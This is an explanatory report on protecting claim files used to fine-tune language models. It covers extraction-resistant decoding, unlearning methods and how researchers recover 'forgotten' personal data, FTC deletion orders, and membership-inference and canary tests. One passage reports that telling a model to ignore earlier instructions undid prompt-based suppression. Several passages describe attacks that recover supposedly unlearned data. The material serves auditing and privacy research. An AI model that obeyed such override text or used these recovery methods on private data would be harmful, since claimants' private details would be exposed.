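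Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) report in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* that private fine-tuning often makes a model noticeably worse or requires much more computing. They propose a narrower guarantee that aims only to prevent extraction of training data. It builds on a method that combines two models trained on different data. For each possible next token, the software takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If only one model has memorized a claimant's phone number, the other model should keep the number's probability low.

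The simple version can fail when one model is very confident. In the paper's example with ten possible tokens, one model gives a memorized token a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, while the second model gives all ten a probability of 0.1. Taking the lower probability for each token gives 0.1 for the memorized token and 0.01 for each of the others, which add up to 0.19. After rescaling, the memorized token still has a probability of 0.1/0.19, or 53%.

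Segal and colleagues instead measure each probability relative to that model's typical probability before taking the lower value. This reduces the memorized token's probability to 15%. They also keep only the changes from fine-tuning that matter most for the next token, and otherwise follow the base model. In their tests, the full method resisted extraction better than earlier methods of this type, with no visible loss of quality.

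This looks more practical than differential privacy for a vendor that wants good letters, but it protects less. It assumes that, for any given prompt, at least one of the models is safe. If one claimant's emails were in both training sets, both models might memorize the phone number, so the vendor would have to keep related files in the same training set. The protection also applies only to the combined output, so anyone who obtained the individual models could bypass it by querying them directly. A differentially private model keeps its guarantee even if someone steals the weights.

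### Influence and permission

None of these methods would make a training job comply with the insurer's original clause. Differential privacy limits how much each claim file can influence the model, but the vendor still has to read the file, calculate its gradient and use it to improve a product. If ε is very small, the insurer might accept that the breach did little harm to claimants, but the vendor could still gain from patterns across thousands of the insurer's files.

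The methods are more useful for writing a clause that permits some training. The insurer could allow an adapter that only its own staff may use, require the vendor to delete it when the contract ends, and set a maximum ε for each claimant. For a shared model, it could set a maximum ε for the insurer as a whole. The clause should specify the unit ε applies to as well as its value, because an ε of 2 for each client is a much stronger guarantee than an ε of 2 for each 1,024-token sequence.

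## Can data be removed from a model after training?

A vendor that has trained a model on claim files can be sure of removing them only by retraining the model without them or deleting it. Methods that need less computation adjust the weights until the model stops repeating the files, but researchers have often restored what these methods seemed to remove. These methods may still protect the files well enough from people who can only send the model questions.

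### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The data to remove is the forget set, *F*, and the rest of the training data, *D*, is the retain set. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires the result to have the same probability distribution as a model trained without *F*:

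Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) has the same distribution as Train(*D* without *F*)

Xu, Du and colleagues stress that giving the same answers to a finite list of prompts does not meet this standard. Approximate unlearning allows a small gap between the two distributions. A common version borrows its inequality from differential privacy. For every set of possible results *S*:

Pr[unlearned model ∈ *S*] ≤ *e^ε* × Pr[retrained model ∈ *S*] + δ

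The inequality must also hold with the two models swapped. Differential privacy limits every record's influence in advance, whereas unlearning removes chosen records afterwards.

Many papers use "machine unlearning" for something weaker than removing data from a model. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a position paper, argues for reserving the term for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified "forget set" of data. It recommends naming other methods for what they do, such as suppressing certain outputs, scrambling the model's internal calculations, replacing one fact with another or training the model to refuse. The distinction matters for contracts because a vendor that promises to "unlearn" a claim file could mean any of these.

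### Training in shards

Retraining from scratch is the simplest exact method, but repeating it for every deletion from a large model costs too much. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which prepares for deletions. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The software then combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Deleting a record means retraining only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also adds each shard's data to training in slices and saves a copy of the model after each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the record was added.

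With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most 5% of the data, but scattered deletions soon use up the saving. Each random deletion misses a given shard with a probability of 0.95, so the expected number of shards affected by *n* deletions is:

20 × (1 − 0.95*ⁿ*)

Ten deletions affect about eight shards, and 50 affect about 18.5, or 92% of the data.

The insurer's clause would make deletions easier to plan, because every file has a known deletion date. The vendor could put files that arrive in the same week in one shard, then discard that shard's model when the first file is due for deletion, without retraining anything. However, each model would learn from only a small part of the data, and running 20 large language models to write one letter would be expensive. The approach is more practical for small components such as adapters, or for removable experts like FlexOlmo's.

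### Adjusting the weights

Most unlearning research on language models tries to imitate retraining with a short burst of extra training. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set out the most common methods. They start from the loss that ordinary training reduces, which measures how badly the model predicts a text *x* of *n* tokens:

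ℓ(*x*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log P(*xᵢ* | *x₁*, …, *xᵢ₋₁*)

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Written as a quantity to minimise, its loss is:

L(gradient ascent) = −(average ℓ over *F*)

This loss has no lower limit, so the method can go on pushing until the model produces nonsense on every subject. Gradient difference counteracts the damage by also training normally on a sample *R* of the retain set:

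L(gradient difference) = −(average ℓ over *F*) + λ × (average ℓ over *R*)

The number λ sets the weight given to the retained data. Another variant, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, instead penalises changes from the model's original predictions on *R*.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the pressure on a text as the model becomes less likely to produce it. If *r* is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is:

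L(NPO) = average over *F* of (2/β) × log(1 + *r^β*)

The number β controls how quickly the pressure falls. If β is 1, the pressure in NPO starts out as strong as in gradient ascent and drops to about 2% of that once a text is only a hundredth as likely as before.

Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or alter its internal calculations. The best known of the latter is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the numbers the model computes from the forget set towards a random direction.

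### How researchers score forgetting

On TOFU, a widely used benchmark, researchers fine-tune a model on 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs. The dataset is small enough for researchers to train a second model without the removed part and compare the two. For each question, they calculate the probability each model assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones. A statistical test then compares the two models' results and gives a p-value, called forget quality. A value near zero means the models clearly differ.

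By this measure, most older methods fail when the forget set is large. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient difference and NPO both scored 0.00, and the best older method scored 0.16. The paper's own method scored 0.72, but a high p-value means only that the test found no difference in one statistic, so it doesn't establish that the models are the same.

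Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and only count how often the model fails to give the right answer. A model that refuses every question then gets an excellent score, even though a retrained model would often give a partly correct answer. Other benchmarks have similar gaps. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, has no retrained model for comparison. WMDP tests whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge, not whether a developer has removed a particular dataset. MUSE compares the model with a retrained one to measure privacy leakage, but not to measure copied text.

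Counting failures also does not measure the general skills a model has learned from the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on worked solutions to mathematical problems. A developer could stop it from answering those problems while leaving it better at mathematics. The same applies to the insurer's methods for spotting staged accidents.

Too much forgetting can reveal that data was deleted. If a model writes normal letters about everyone except one claimant, for whom it produces gibberish, an outsider can guess that the vendor once had that person's file and removed it. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tests 11 unlearning methods for this kind of leak. It also measures how well each method forgets, how well it preserves the model's other abilities, and whether the provider can show that it treated the deleted data differently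 from the rest. None of the 11 methods passed all four tests.

### Recovering "forgotten" postcodes

Hu and colleagues tested whether an auditor with access to a model's weights could recover personal details that had supposedly been removed. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on these details. DeepSeek-7B could then reproduce all of them. The researchers used five methods to remove one type of detail at a time, for either five or 20 people.

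The auditor knew the question and all of the answer except the detail itself. Gradient ascent makes the right answer very unlikely, which tends to push the correct letters and digits to the bottom of the model's ranking. The auditor therefore chose the least likely letter or digit at each step.

After unlearning by gradient ascent with a KL penalty, for example, DeepSeek-7B answered with a string of sixes, sevens and eights when asked for one invented person's postcode. The auditor's method recovered the correct postcode, N5J2E7. Across all the postcodes the model was meant to forget, the method recovered nearly 97%, measured by matching characters. The test covered only five people's postcodes, so the exact figure is uncertain. But when applied to a model retrained without the data, the same method recovered no more of the postcodes than that model's own answers did, which is good evidence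 that the unlearned model still contained them.

Training the model to say "I don't know" worked no better. The auditor ignored the refusal and took the most likely digits, which reduced the apparent forgetting of birth years from 82% to 3%. NPO held up better but still left some trace of the postcodes. When the auditor listed many likely postcodes, the closest was nearer to the correct one than the closest of the same number of random guesses.

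Another way to recover unlearned knowledge is quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that it could restore much of what a model had apparently forgotten. Hu and colleagues tested it on birth years and insurance numbers and found that it barely helped to recover them. The table shows how much of the insurance number the auditor got wrong, so a low figure means that the auditor recovered most of it.

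| Unlearning method | Normal answer (% wrong) | Four-bit weights (% wrong) | Least likely digits (% wrong) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 87 | 87 | 36 |
| Gradient difference | 93 | 91 | 16 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 100 | 100 | 11 |
| NPO | 87 | 84 | 84 |

Stronger unlearning could defeat the auditor, but it usually weakened the model's other abilities. At one setting, the auditor recovered nothing, but the model could no longer answer questions about the other people either. The attack also relies on knowing the format of the missing detail, but claim files contain many details with a known format, such as policy numbers, phone numbers and dates of birth.

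### Relearning from a little data

Further training can also bring forgotten data back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested this on Yi-6B, an open model that originally scored 78.9% on the forget set. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent at a moderate strength, it scored 9.1% on the forget set and 6.2% on the retain set, so it seemed to have lost nearly everything. Brief fine-tuning on the forget set restored the scores to 80.0% and 65.0%. At a higher strength, the forget-set score fell to zero and fine-tuning raised it only to 2.1%, but the model's other abilities did not recover either.

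Xu, Yue and colleagues found that 10% of the forget set was enough for an attacker to recover the removed data in their main experiments. This matters because an attacker who already has the whole set has little need to recover it. They also found one method that seemed to remove data permanently while keeping most of the model's other abilities. In that test, however, the attacker could retrain only on other data, and the model's score on the retain set still fell from 65.5% to 53.5%.

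A fairer test is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and check whether the others return. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried to remove a set of cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the two groups to share as little information as possible. The model originally answered 57.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. One removal method reduced this to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but retraining raised it to 55.8%. Since the retraining data did not include the tested facts, the model must still have held most of them.

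According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous abilities suppressed by RMU, an unlearning method. A vendor could therefore accidentally undo its own unlearning the next time it updates the model.

High forgetting scores are a poor guide to whether a method can withstand relearning. In its own comparison on TOFU's 1% split, *BLADE* (2026) reports that an AI judge gave its new method an overall score of 0.970, against 0.828 for the closest rival. It also reports that both methods performed worse when researchers retrained the models on the data they were meant to forget.

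In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing 19 removal methods on personal details, mainly from the Enron email archive. They tried to recover the details with direct questions, prompts containing a few examples, and fine-tuning. Most methods mainly changed the model's final layers, which turn its internal calculations into words, and left the earlier layers largely intact. Chen and colleagues developed better strategies, but fine-tuning could still recover about 30% of the details.

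An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation. They inserted intermediate values from a fully trained model into a model that had not been trained on the forget set. The second model's accuracy on that set rose from 61% to 100%. The first model's middle layers therefore already contained the answer, and the later layers only had to convert it into output. A method that changes only those later layers does not remove the answer.

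### What theory rules out

Some forms of unlearning can't work in general, however well engineers design them. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that a method that receives only the trained model and the files to delete may not have enough information to determine what a model retrained without those files would look like.

Suppose a simple model flags every claim at or above the smallest fraudulent claim in its training data. One insurer trains it on fraudulent claims of $5,000 and $6,000, and another on fraudulent claims of $5,000 and $9,000. Both models have a threshold of $5,000. Retraining without the $5,000 claim would raise the first insurer's threshold to $6,000 and the second's to $9,000. But unlearning software that receives only the model and the deleted claim gets the same inputs in both cases, so it can't determine which threshold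 is right.

The software could find the right answer if the model had also stored the other claims. Radić and colleagues prove that a simple model of this kind must retain roughly *m* times as much information about its training data to support up to *m* deletions as it would under ordinary learning. Their examples are much simpler than language models, but the need to retain extra information could arise wherever training discards information.

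Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, identify a similar problem with the order of training. Developers usually train a model in stages, and two models that see the same datasets in different orders end up with slightly different weights. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, gradient ascent makes this difference grow. After enough steps, the squared distance between the two models' predictions is at least:

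*c* × (1 + ρ)^(2*t*)

Here *t* is the number of steps, and *c* and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and settings. If ρ is 0.05, the bound grows by a factor of about 17,000 in 100 steps. The two models then can't both match the same retrained model, so a method that ignores the order of training must fail on at least one of them.

They found a similar divergence in real language models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning method. The effect on mathematical accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Models were also slowest to forget the data they had learned last, which would be a problem for a vendor that had recently fine-tuned on claim files.

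The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It compares both models with a single retrained one, although retraining with the data in a different order would give a somewhat different result. It also doesn't apply to methods that use retained data or, like SISA, prepare for deletion during training.

### When suppression is enough

Most of the recovery methods above require the model's weights, its internal probabilities or permission to fine-tune it. A claimant or another client who can only type questions has none of these. If the aim is to stop such people from seeing a diagnosis, a model that reliably withholds it may protect the claimant almost as well as one that never learned it.

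How the vendor suppresses the data still affects how easily a user can recover it. *DUET* (2026) compares methods on 500 questions about Harry Potter. An instruction placed before each question reduced a model's score from 39.99 to 4.52, but telling the model to ignore earlier instructions brought it back to 37.62. DUET's own method trains a model to behave as if it had been given a suppressing instruction. The trained model's score rose only from 5.98 to 7.27 under the same attack.

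Tiwary and colleagues go further by using an unlearned model as a filter. The original model drafts an answer, and the software calculates how much more likely the draft is under the original model than under the unlearned one. A large gap suggests that the draft contains forgotten data, so the software rejects it and has the original model try again without the words already rejected. In their tests, this made the system's forgetting close to that of a retrained model. It also kept the answers from revealing which data the provider had removed.

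The filter can protect claimants from other users, but the vendor has to keep the original model to use the filter. That model still holds everything it learned from the claim files, so the vendor would not meet a duty to delete them. Anyone who stole the original model could use it without the filter.

An interface also offers less protection if it lets customers fine-tune the model. Chen and colleagues note that attackers can use an ordinary fine-tuning service to recover private data without having the weights. A vendor that relies on suppression should therefore not let customers fine-tune the affected model.

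### Methods that resist recovery better

Newer methods are harder to reverse. Xiao and colleagues found that earlier methods mostly change a few dominant patterns in a model's internal calculations, which relearning easily restores. Their method targets the many smaller patterns. Combined with an existing technique, it limited accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning to 31.6%, compared with 37.2% for the existing technique alone. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that resists relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO but not as well as retraining.

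*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) trained a small model on English and Korean text, then trained it further to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. The two models then behaved almost identically, but when both were trained on Korean, the one that had seen it before learned it much faster. This is strong evidence that even a near-perfect match in outputs doesn't prove that a model has lost the underlying ability.

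By contrast, a new model trained from random weights to imitate the outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. The new model had learned the wanted abilities through imitation, but not the hidden ability in Korean. The method also worked fairly well when the new model imitated one that had gone through ordinary unlearning.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper method called UNDO. It suppresses the unwanted ability, partly scrambles the weights, and then trains the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. The scrambling step is:

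new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

A higher α destroys more of the original model, which makes the removal harder to reverse but means the repair takes more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computing power needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

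These results are encouraging, but they come mainly from small models and from removing broad abilities, such as reading Korean or multiplying numbers, which is a different task from removing one claimant's phone number. UNDO also saves at most 40% of the cost of retraining, which matters for a large base model but much less for an adapter. If the vendor trained an adapter on a few thousand claim files, it could probably afford to discard it and train a new one without the deleted files. The removal would then be exact, and the vendor would not have to rely on tests of what the old weights still contain.

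### Orders to delete the model

Deleting the whole model avoids having to find a particular record in its weights. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has required this in several cases against companies it accused of misusing personal data.

In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over claims that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept their photos after they deactivated their accounts. The order gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with the users' biometric data. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected from children without parental consent.

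The Rite Aid order, announced in December 2023, followed complaints that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same. The FTC also banned it for five years from using facial recognition for security.

Unlike the Everalbum order, the 2023 order in the Amazon Alexa case didn't require the company to destroy models it had already trained. The government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings for too long and failing to honour parents' deletion requests. Amazon paid $25 million and had to delete certain recordings and inactive child accounts. The order also barred it from using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve its products. These terms mainly prevented Amazon from gaining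 more from the data, without taking away what it had already gained, as the Everalbum order did.

The FTC has also applied the remedy to data brokers. In January 2025, it finalised an order requiring Gravy Analytics, which sold location data from mobile phones, to delete its historic data and products developed from it. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu, Du and colleagues report that OpenAI later had the decision set aside in court.

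Such orders suit a small model built mostly from improperly obtained data. They are harder to justify for a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and gained only a tiny part of its abilities from the disputed files. If the insurer's contract lets the vendor train an adapter but requires the vendor to delete it, the insurer could extend that duty to any model trained on the adapter's output.

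The FTC relies heavily on a company's own word that it has complied. Everalbum, for example, had to send the agency a written statement confirming each deletion, under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand further reports and records, and companies that break an order risk civil penalties. These checks give executives a strong reason not to lie, but they might not uncover a copy of the model on a forgotten backup or an engineer's computer. The FTC also couldn't confirm deletion by inspecting the company's remaining models, because no one can prove from the weights alone that data has been removed.

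## Can an outsider tell whether data was used in training?

An outsider who can only query a model usually can't tell whether its developer trained on a particular file. Statistical tests can find weak evidence of training, but the file's owner can't work out how often they would give a false positive. An owner can solve this problem by hiding randomly chosen text in the data before sharing it. If the insurer does this with its claim files, it can later test the model for that text and calculate the risk of a false positive exactly. A vendor might still strip out the text before training, so failing to detect it doesn't prove that the vendor complied with the contract.

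### How membership inference works

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied membership inference, the statistical test for whether a record was in the training data, as a threat to privacy. They tested models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where even revealing that a person appears is sensitive. The insurer would instead use the same kind of test to catch a vendor that had broken the ban on training.

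The simplest test measures the model's loss, or prediction error, on a claim file. Training on the file lowers this loss, so a low loss might be a sign of training, but a file full of standard policy wording has a low loss under almost any model. The tester therefore needs to know whether the loss is lower than it would be if the model had not been trained on the file.

To find out, researchers train reference models, some with the file and some without it. The likelihood-ratio test then compares how probable the observed loss is in each group:

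Λ = p(observed loss | trained with the file) / p(observed loss | trained without the file)

Suppose the loss averages 2.0 in models trained with the file and 2.2 in models trained without it. In both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the vendor's model has a loss of 2.0, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 7.4. At 2.1, Λ is 1, and the result is equally likely under either explanation. The tester chooses a threshold and accuses the vendor if Λ exceeds it.

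The threshold determines two error rates. The true-positive rate is the share of training files that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other files that it flags. Together they determine how much a positive result is worth:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

If the insurer believes that one vendor in 20 would break the ban, the probability of a breach before the test is 5%. A positive result from a test that flags half of all training files and a quarter of other files raises that probability only to about 10%. If the same test flagged only 0.1% of other files, a positive result would raise it to 96%.

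Researchers often report a different figure, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen training item scores higher than a randomly chosen item from outside the training set, so random guessing gives 0.5. A test can have a fairly high AUC and still be nearly useless at the low false-positive rates needed to support an accusation.

### Old text and new text

Some early tests on language models reported an AUC above 0.7, but many compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text written afterwards. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of this choice in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by running five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights and public training data. When both groups of text came from the same source and period, no test reached an AUC of 0.6, except on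 computer code.

They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training articles. The AUC of the best test on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model had not changed. The newer articles contained names and topics that were not in the training data, so the test was mostly distinguishing old articles from new ones. An insurer that compared last year's claim files with this year's could make the same mistake, for example if it had changed its letter templates in between.

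In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether better tests would solve the problem. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each likelihood-ratio test. When they trained in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model.

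More passes over the data made detection easier. In one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. A vendor that fine-tuned on a few thousand claim files would probably make several passes, so those files may be easier to detect than text from a model's original training data. But in another model, 287 of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training data had not been used in training.

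### The newest results

Two papers from October 2026 use the open OLMo 2 models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on models with one billion to 32 billion weights. They matched training texts with unseen ones by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. As a check, they tried to identify the training texts with a program that used only the words, and it did no better than chance.

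The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares a text's loss with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Larger models were easier to test up to 13 billion weights, but not beyond. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups of text, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, so a careless comparison could change the result more than any improvement in the test.

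Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an experiment closer to a medical trial. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty, chose one from each pair at random, and inserted it into a rerun of part of OLMo 2 1B's official training. The developer's own run used the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it showed how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on them.

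Across 4,832 pairs of new documents, a single appearance in training made each token about 2% more probable on average. The effect was clear across the group but too small to identify most individual documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test caught 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one in 20 of the documents tested had been used in training, only 17% of the documents flagged by this test would have been used in training.

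An improved score raised the detection rate to 8.8%. With a separate threshold for each source, the main test detected 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Claim files mix short, formulaic letters with long reports, so neither figure reliably indicates how many the insurer could detect. The insurer would also lack the nearly perfect comparison model that made these results possible.

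### The missing comparison model

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this last obstacle is fatal for commercial models. The false-positive rate they want is:

Pr[the test flags the file | the developer trained on everything else but not the file]

To measure it, the tester would have to retrain the model many times without the file. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

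Testers commonly measure the false-positive rate on other files that the developer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues object that a low rate on those files doesn't establish a low rate for the disputed one. In their hypothetical example, a model that wasn't trained on the disputed file still has a 50% chance of predicting it unusually well, but never predicts the comparison files unusually well. The tester would measure a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for the disputed file is 50%. The matched comparison that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use for memorized passages also depends on suitable controls.

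Comparing text from just before and just after the training cutoff removes most of the differences caused by date. However, this method can test only text from that short period, and the developer may have collected its data earlier or updated the model later.

Another proposal compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews and fan fiction about him. This objection is weaker for claim files, which nobody discusses online, but a finished report still differs from its drafts in ways that may affect the model's loss.

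Their argument is convincing for a model with secret training data, with the exception they make for extracting long, distinctive passages. It is less conclusive if the vendor fine-tuned an open model, because the insurer could download the original, which was not trained on its files, and use that for comparison. In the OLMo 2 experiment, though, the public version of the model from before the last stage of training was a weak substitute for a run without the inserted documents. Using the public version for comparison gave an AUC of 0.603, against 0.767 with that run.

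Training on similar documents makes it harder to tell whether a particular document was used. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted into the training data also became more probable, because the model had trained on other papers. This increase was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of inserting a paper. Likewise, if another client let a vendor train on that client's claim files, the vendor's model would predict all claim files better, including the insurer's.

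### Near-duplicates

A test can also go wrong when the developer trained on a slightly different copy of the disputed file. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag records that merely resemble training data, and pointed out that a company accused in court could use these errors to discredit the person who ran the test.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how often near-duplicates cause false positives in tests of whether a language model was trained on a given text. They took 200 news articles that had slightly different versions elsewhere, and fine-tuned many copies of a model with 2.8 billion weights on varying selections of the text. They set the test's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate when neither the article nor any variant was in the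 training data. When the variants were in the training data but the article itself was not, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7% of the time. This problem did not occur for articles with no variants.

If a share π of the files that the vendor didn't use have near-duplicates in its training data, the real false-positive rate is:

(1 − π) × rate without near-duplicates + π × rate with near-duplicates

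If π is 10%, a test designed for a 1% false-positive rate would have a real rate of almost 11%. Removing near-duplicates before training doesn't reliably help. After Liu and colleagues deleted the closest variants and retrained, the less similar variants still caused false-positive rates of 92% or more in a test designed for 5%. The tester could allow for variants by including them in the reference models' training data, but would first need to know what they are. Including one of eight variants left a false-positive rate of 70%, and including four reduced it to 6%.

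Claim files contain many near-duplicates. After a collision, both drivers' insurers may hold the same police report and similar repair estimates. If the other driver's insurer had allowed the vendor to train on its copies, a test on this insurer's copies could suggest a breach that never happened. A positive result would still be good evidence that the vendor had trained on this report or one very like it, because the test almost perfectly separated models trained on the variants from models trained on neither the originals nor the variants, with an AUC of 0.98. The insurer would need the vendor's training records to find out which report was used.

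### Canaries and the rank test

An owner who adds random text, called a canary, to the data before sharing it no longer needs to know how a model that was not trained on the data would behave. Zhang and colleagues set out the conditions under which a canary gives sound evidence of training, using a ranking method that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019. The insurer could apply this method as follows.

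1. It generates 1,000 made-up file references in the same format, such as "handler note 7F3K-92QD".
2. It draws one at random, with an equal chance for each, and lodges the list and the result of the draw with a notary.
3. It adds the chosen reference to some of the claim files it sends to the vendor, and never uses the other 999.
4. Later, it obtains the model's score for each of the 1,000 references, placed after the same text that precedes the canary in the files.
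5. It ranks the references from most to least probable.

If the vendor never trained on the files, the model has no connection with the draw. It will find some references more probable than others, perhaps because they look more like ordinary words, but the insurer was equally likely to have drawn any of them. The chance that the canary comes first is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. More generally, for a list of *N* references:

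Pr[the canary ranks in the top *k* | the vendor did not train on it] ≤ *k* / *N*

This holds for any model, and the insurer doesn't need reference models or knowledge of the vendor's other data. The model only has to assign the canary a higher probability than the alternatives, even if it hasn't memorized the canary well enough for anyone to extract it.

The insurer can strengthen the evidence by using several canaries, each drawn from its own list of 1,000. If two canaries rank in the top ten of their lists, the chance of that happening with a model that wasn't trained on the insurer's data is at most 1 in 10,000. Testing many models weakens the evidence. If the insurer tested 20 models that weren't trained on its data, using one canary for each, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one canary ranked first. The insurer should therefore decide in advance which models to test, and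 report every result.

Without the notary, a dishonest insurer could run the test first and then claim to have planted whichever reference scored highest. The insurer should also use a different canary for each vendor so it can tell which vendor leaked the files. It must test the model without retrieval or agent memory. A vendor may still be allowed to store a claim file, and if the software placed that file in the context, the canary would score highly even if the model wasn't trained on it.

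A high rank is evidence that the training data contained the canary, but it does not establish that the model would reveal a claimant's diagnosis. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which studies canaries in fine-tuning, cautions that it is still unclear what recovering a canary implies about other training records.

### What can defeat a canary

A vendor can avoid detection by removing the canary before training. Random strings stand out from ordinary text, and a filter for policy numbers and other identifiers might delete a made-up reference even if the vendor didn't know it was a trap. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about canaries hidden in DNA data, because a developer who can tell them from real sequences can filter them out. A canary that looks like a normal part of a claim file is harder to find, but the alternatives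 it is compared with must look just as normal.

Paraphrasing also removes a canary. If the vendor had a model summarise the claim files and then trained on the summaries, the reference would probably disappear, but much of the useful information would remain. The vendor would still have broken the ban, but this test would not detect it.

Repetition makes a canary easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers more than once and measured how many they could identify at a false-positive rate of 1%.

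| Times the paper appeared in training | Papers identified (%) |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 41 |
| 8 | 79 |

These figures are rough, with about 100 pairs for each repeated group, and a short canary may behave differently from a whole paper. Still, they suggest that the insurer should put the same canary in many files. But deduplication software, which deletes repeated passages, may leave only one copy.

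Later training can weaken the trace too. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in training had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Standard training to make the model follow instructions weakened the trace much less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

A canary reference that appears only in the claim file may leave little trace in the model, because developers often fine-tune a model only to predict the reply, not the file that precedes it. The insurer would do better to include the reference in the approved replies too.

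The insurer also needs scores from the model, but a drafting service normally returns only finished letters. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed a test that uses only text. They gave a model the start of a document, had it write many continuations, and measured how much these overlapped with the real continuation. On GPT-3.5, the test reached an AUC of 0.64 on a benchmark that compares old Wikipedia articles with new ones, so the difference in dates may explain part of that success. More recent models such as GPT-4o were harder to test.

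The insurer could combine this method with the rank test by scoring all 1,000 references by their overlap with the model's output. The limit on false accusations would still hold if the insurer treated every reference alike and counted ties against itself. But the model would have to write at least part of the canary, which requires a much stronger trace than a small difference in probability, so the insurer would be wise to negotiate access to scores in the contract.

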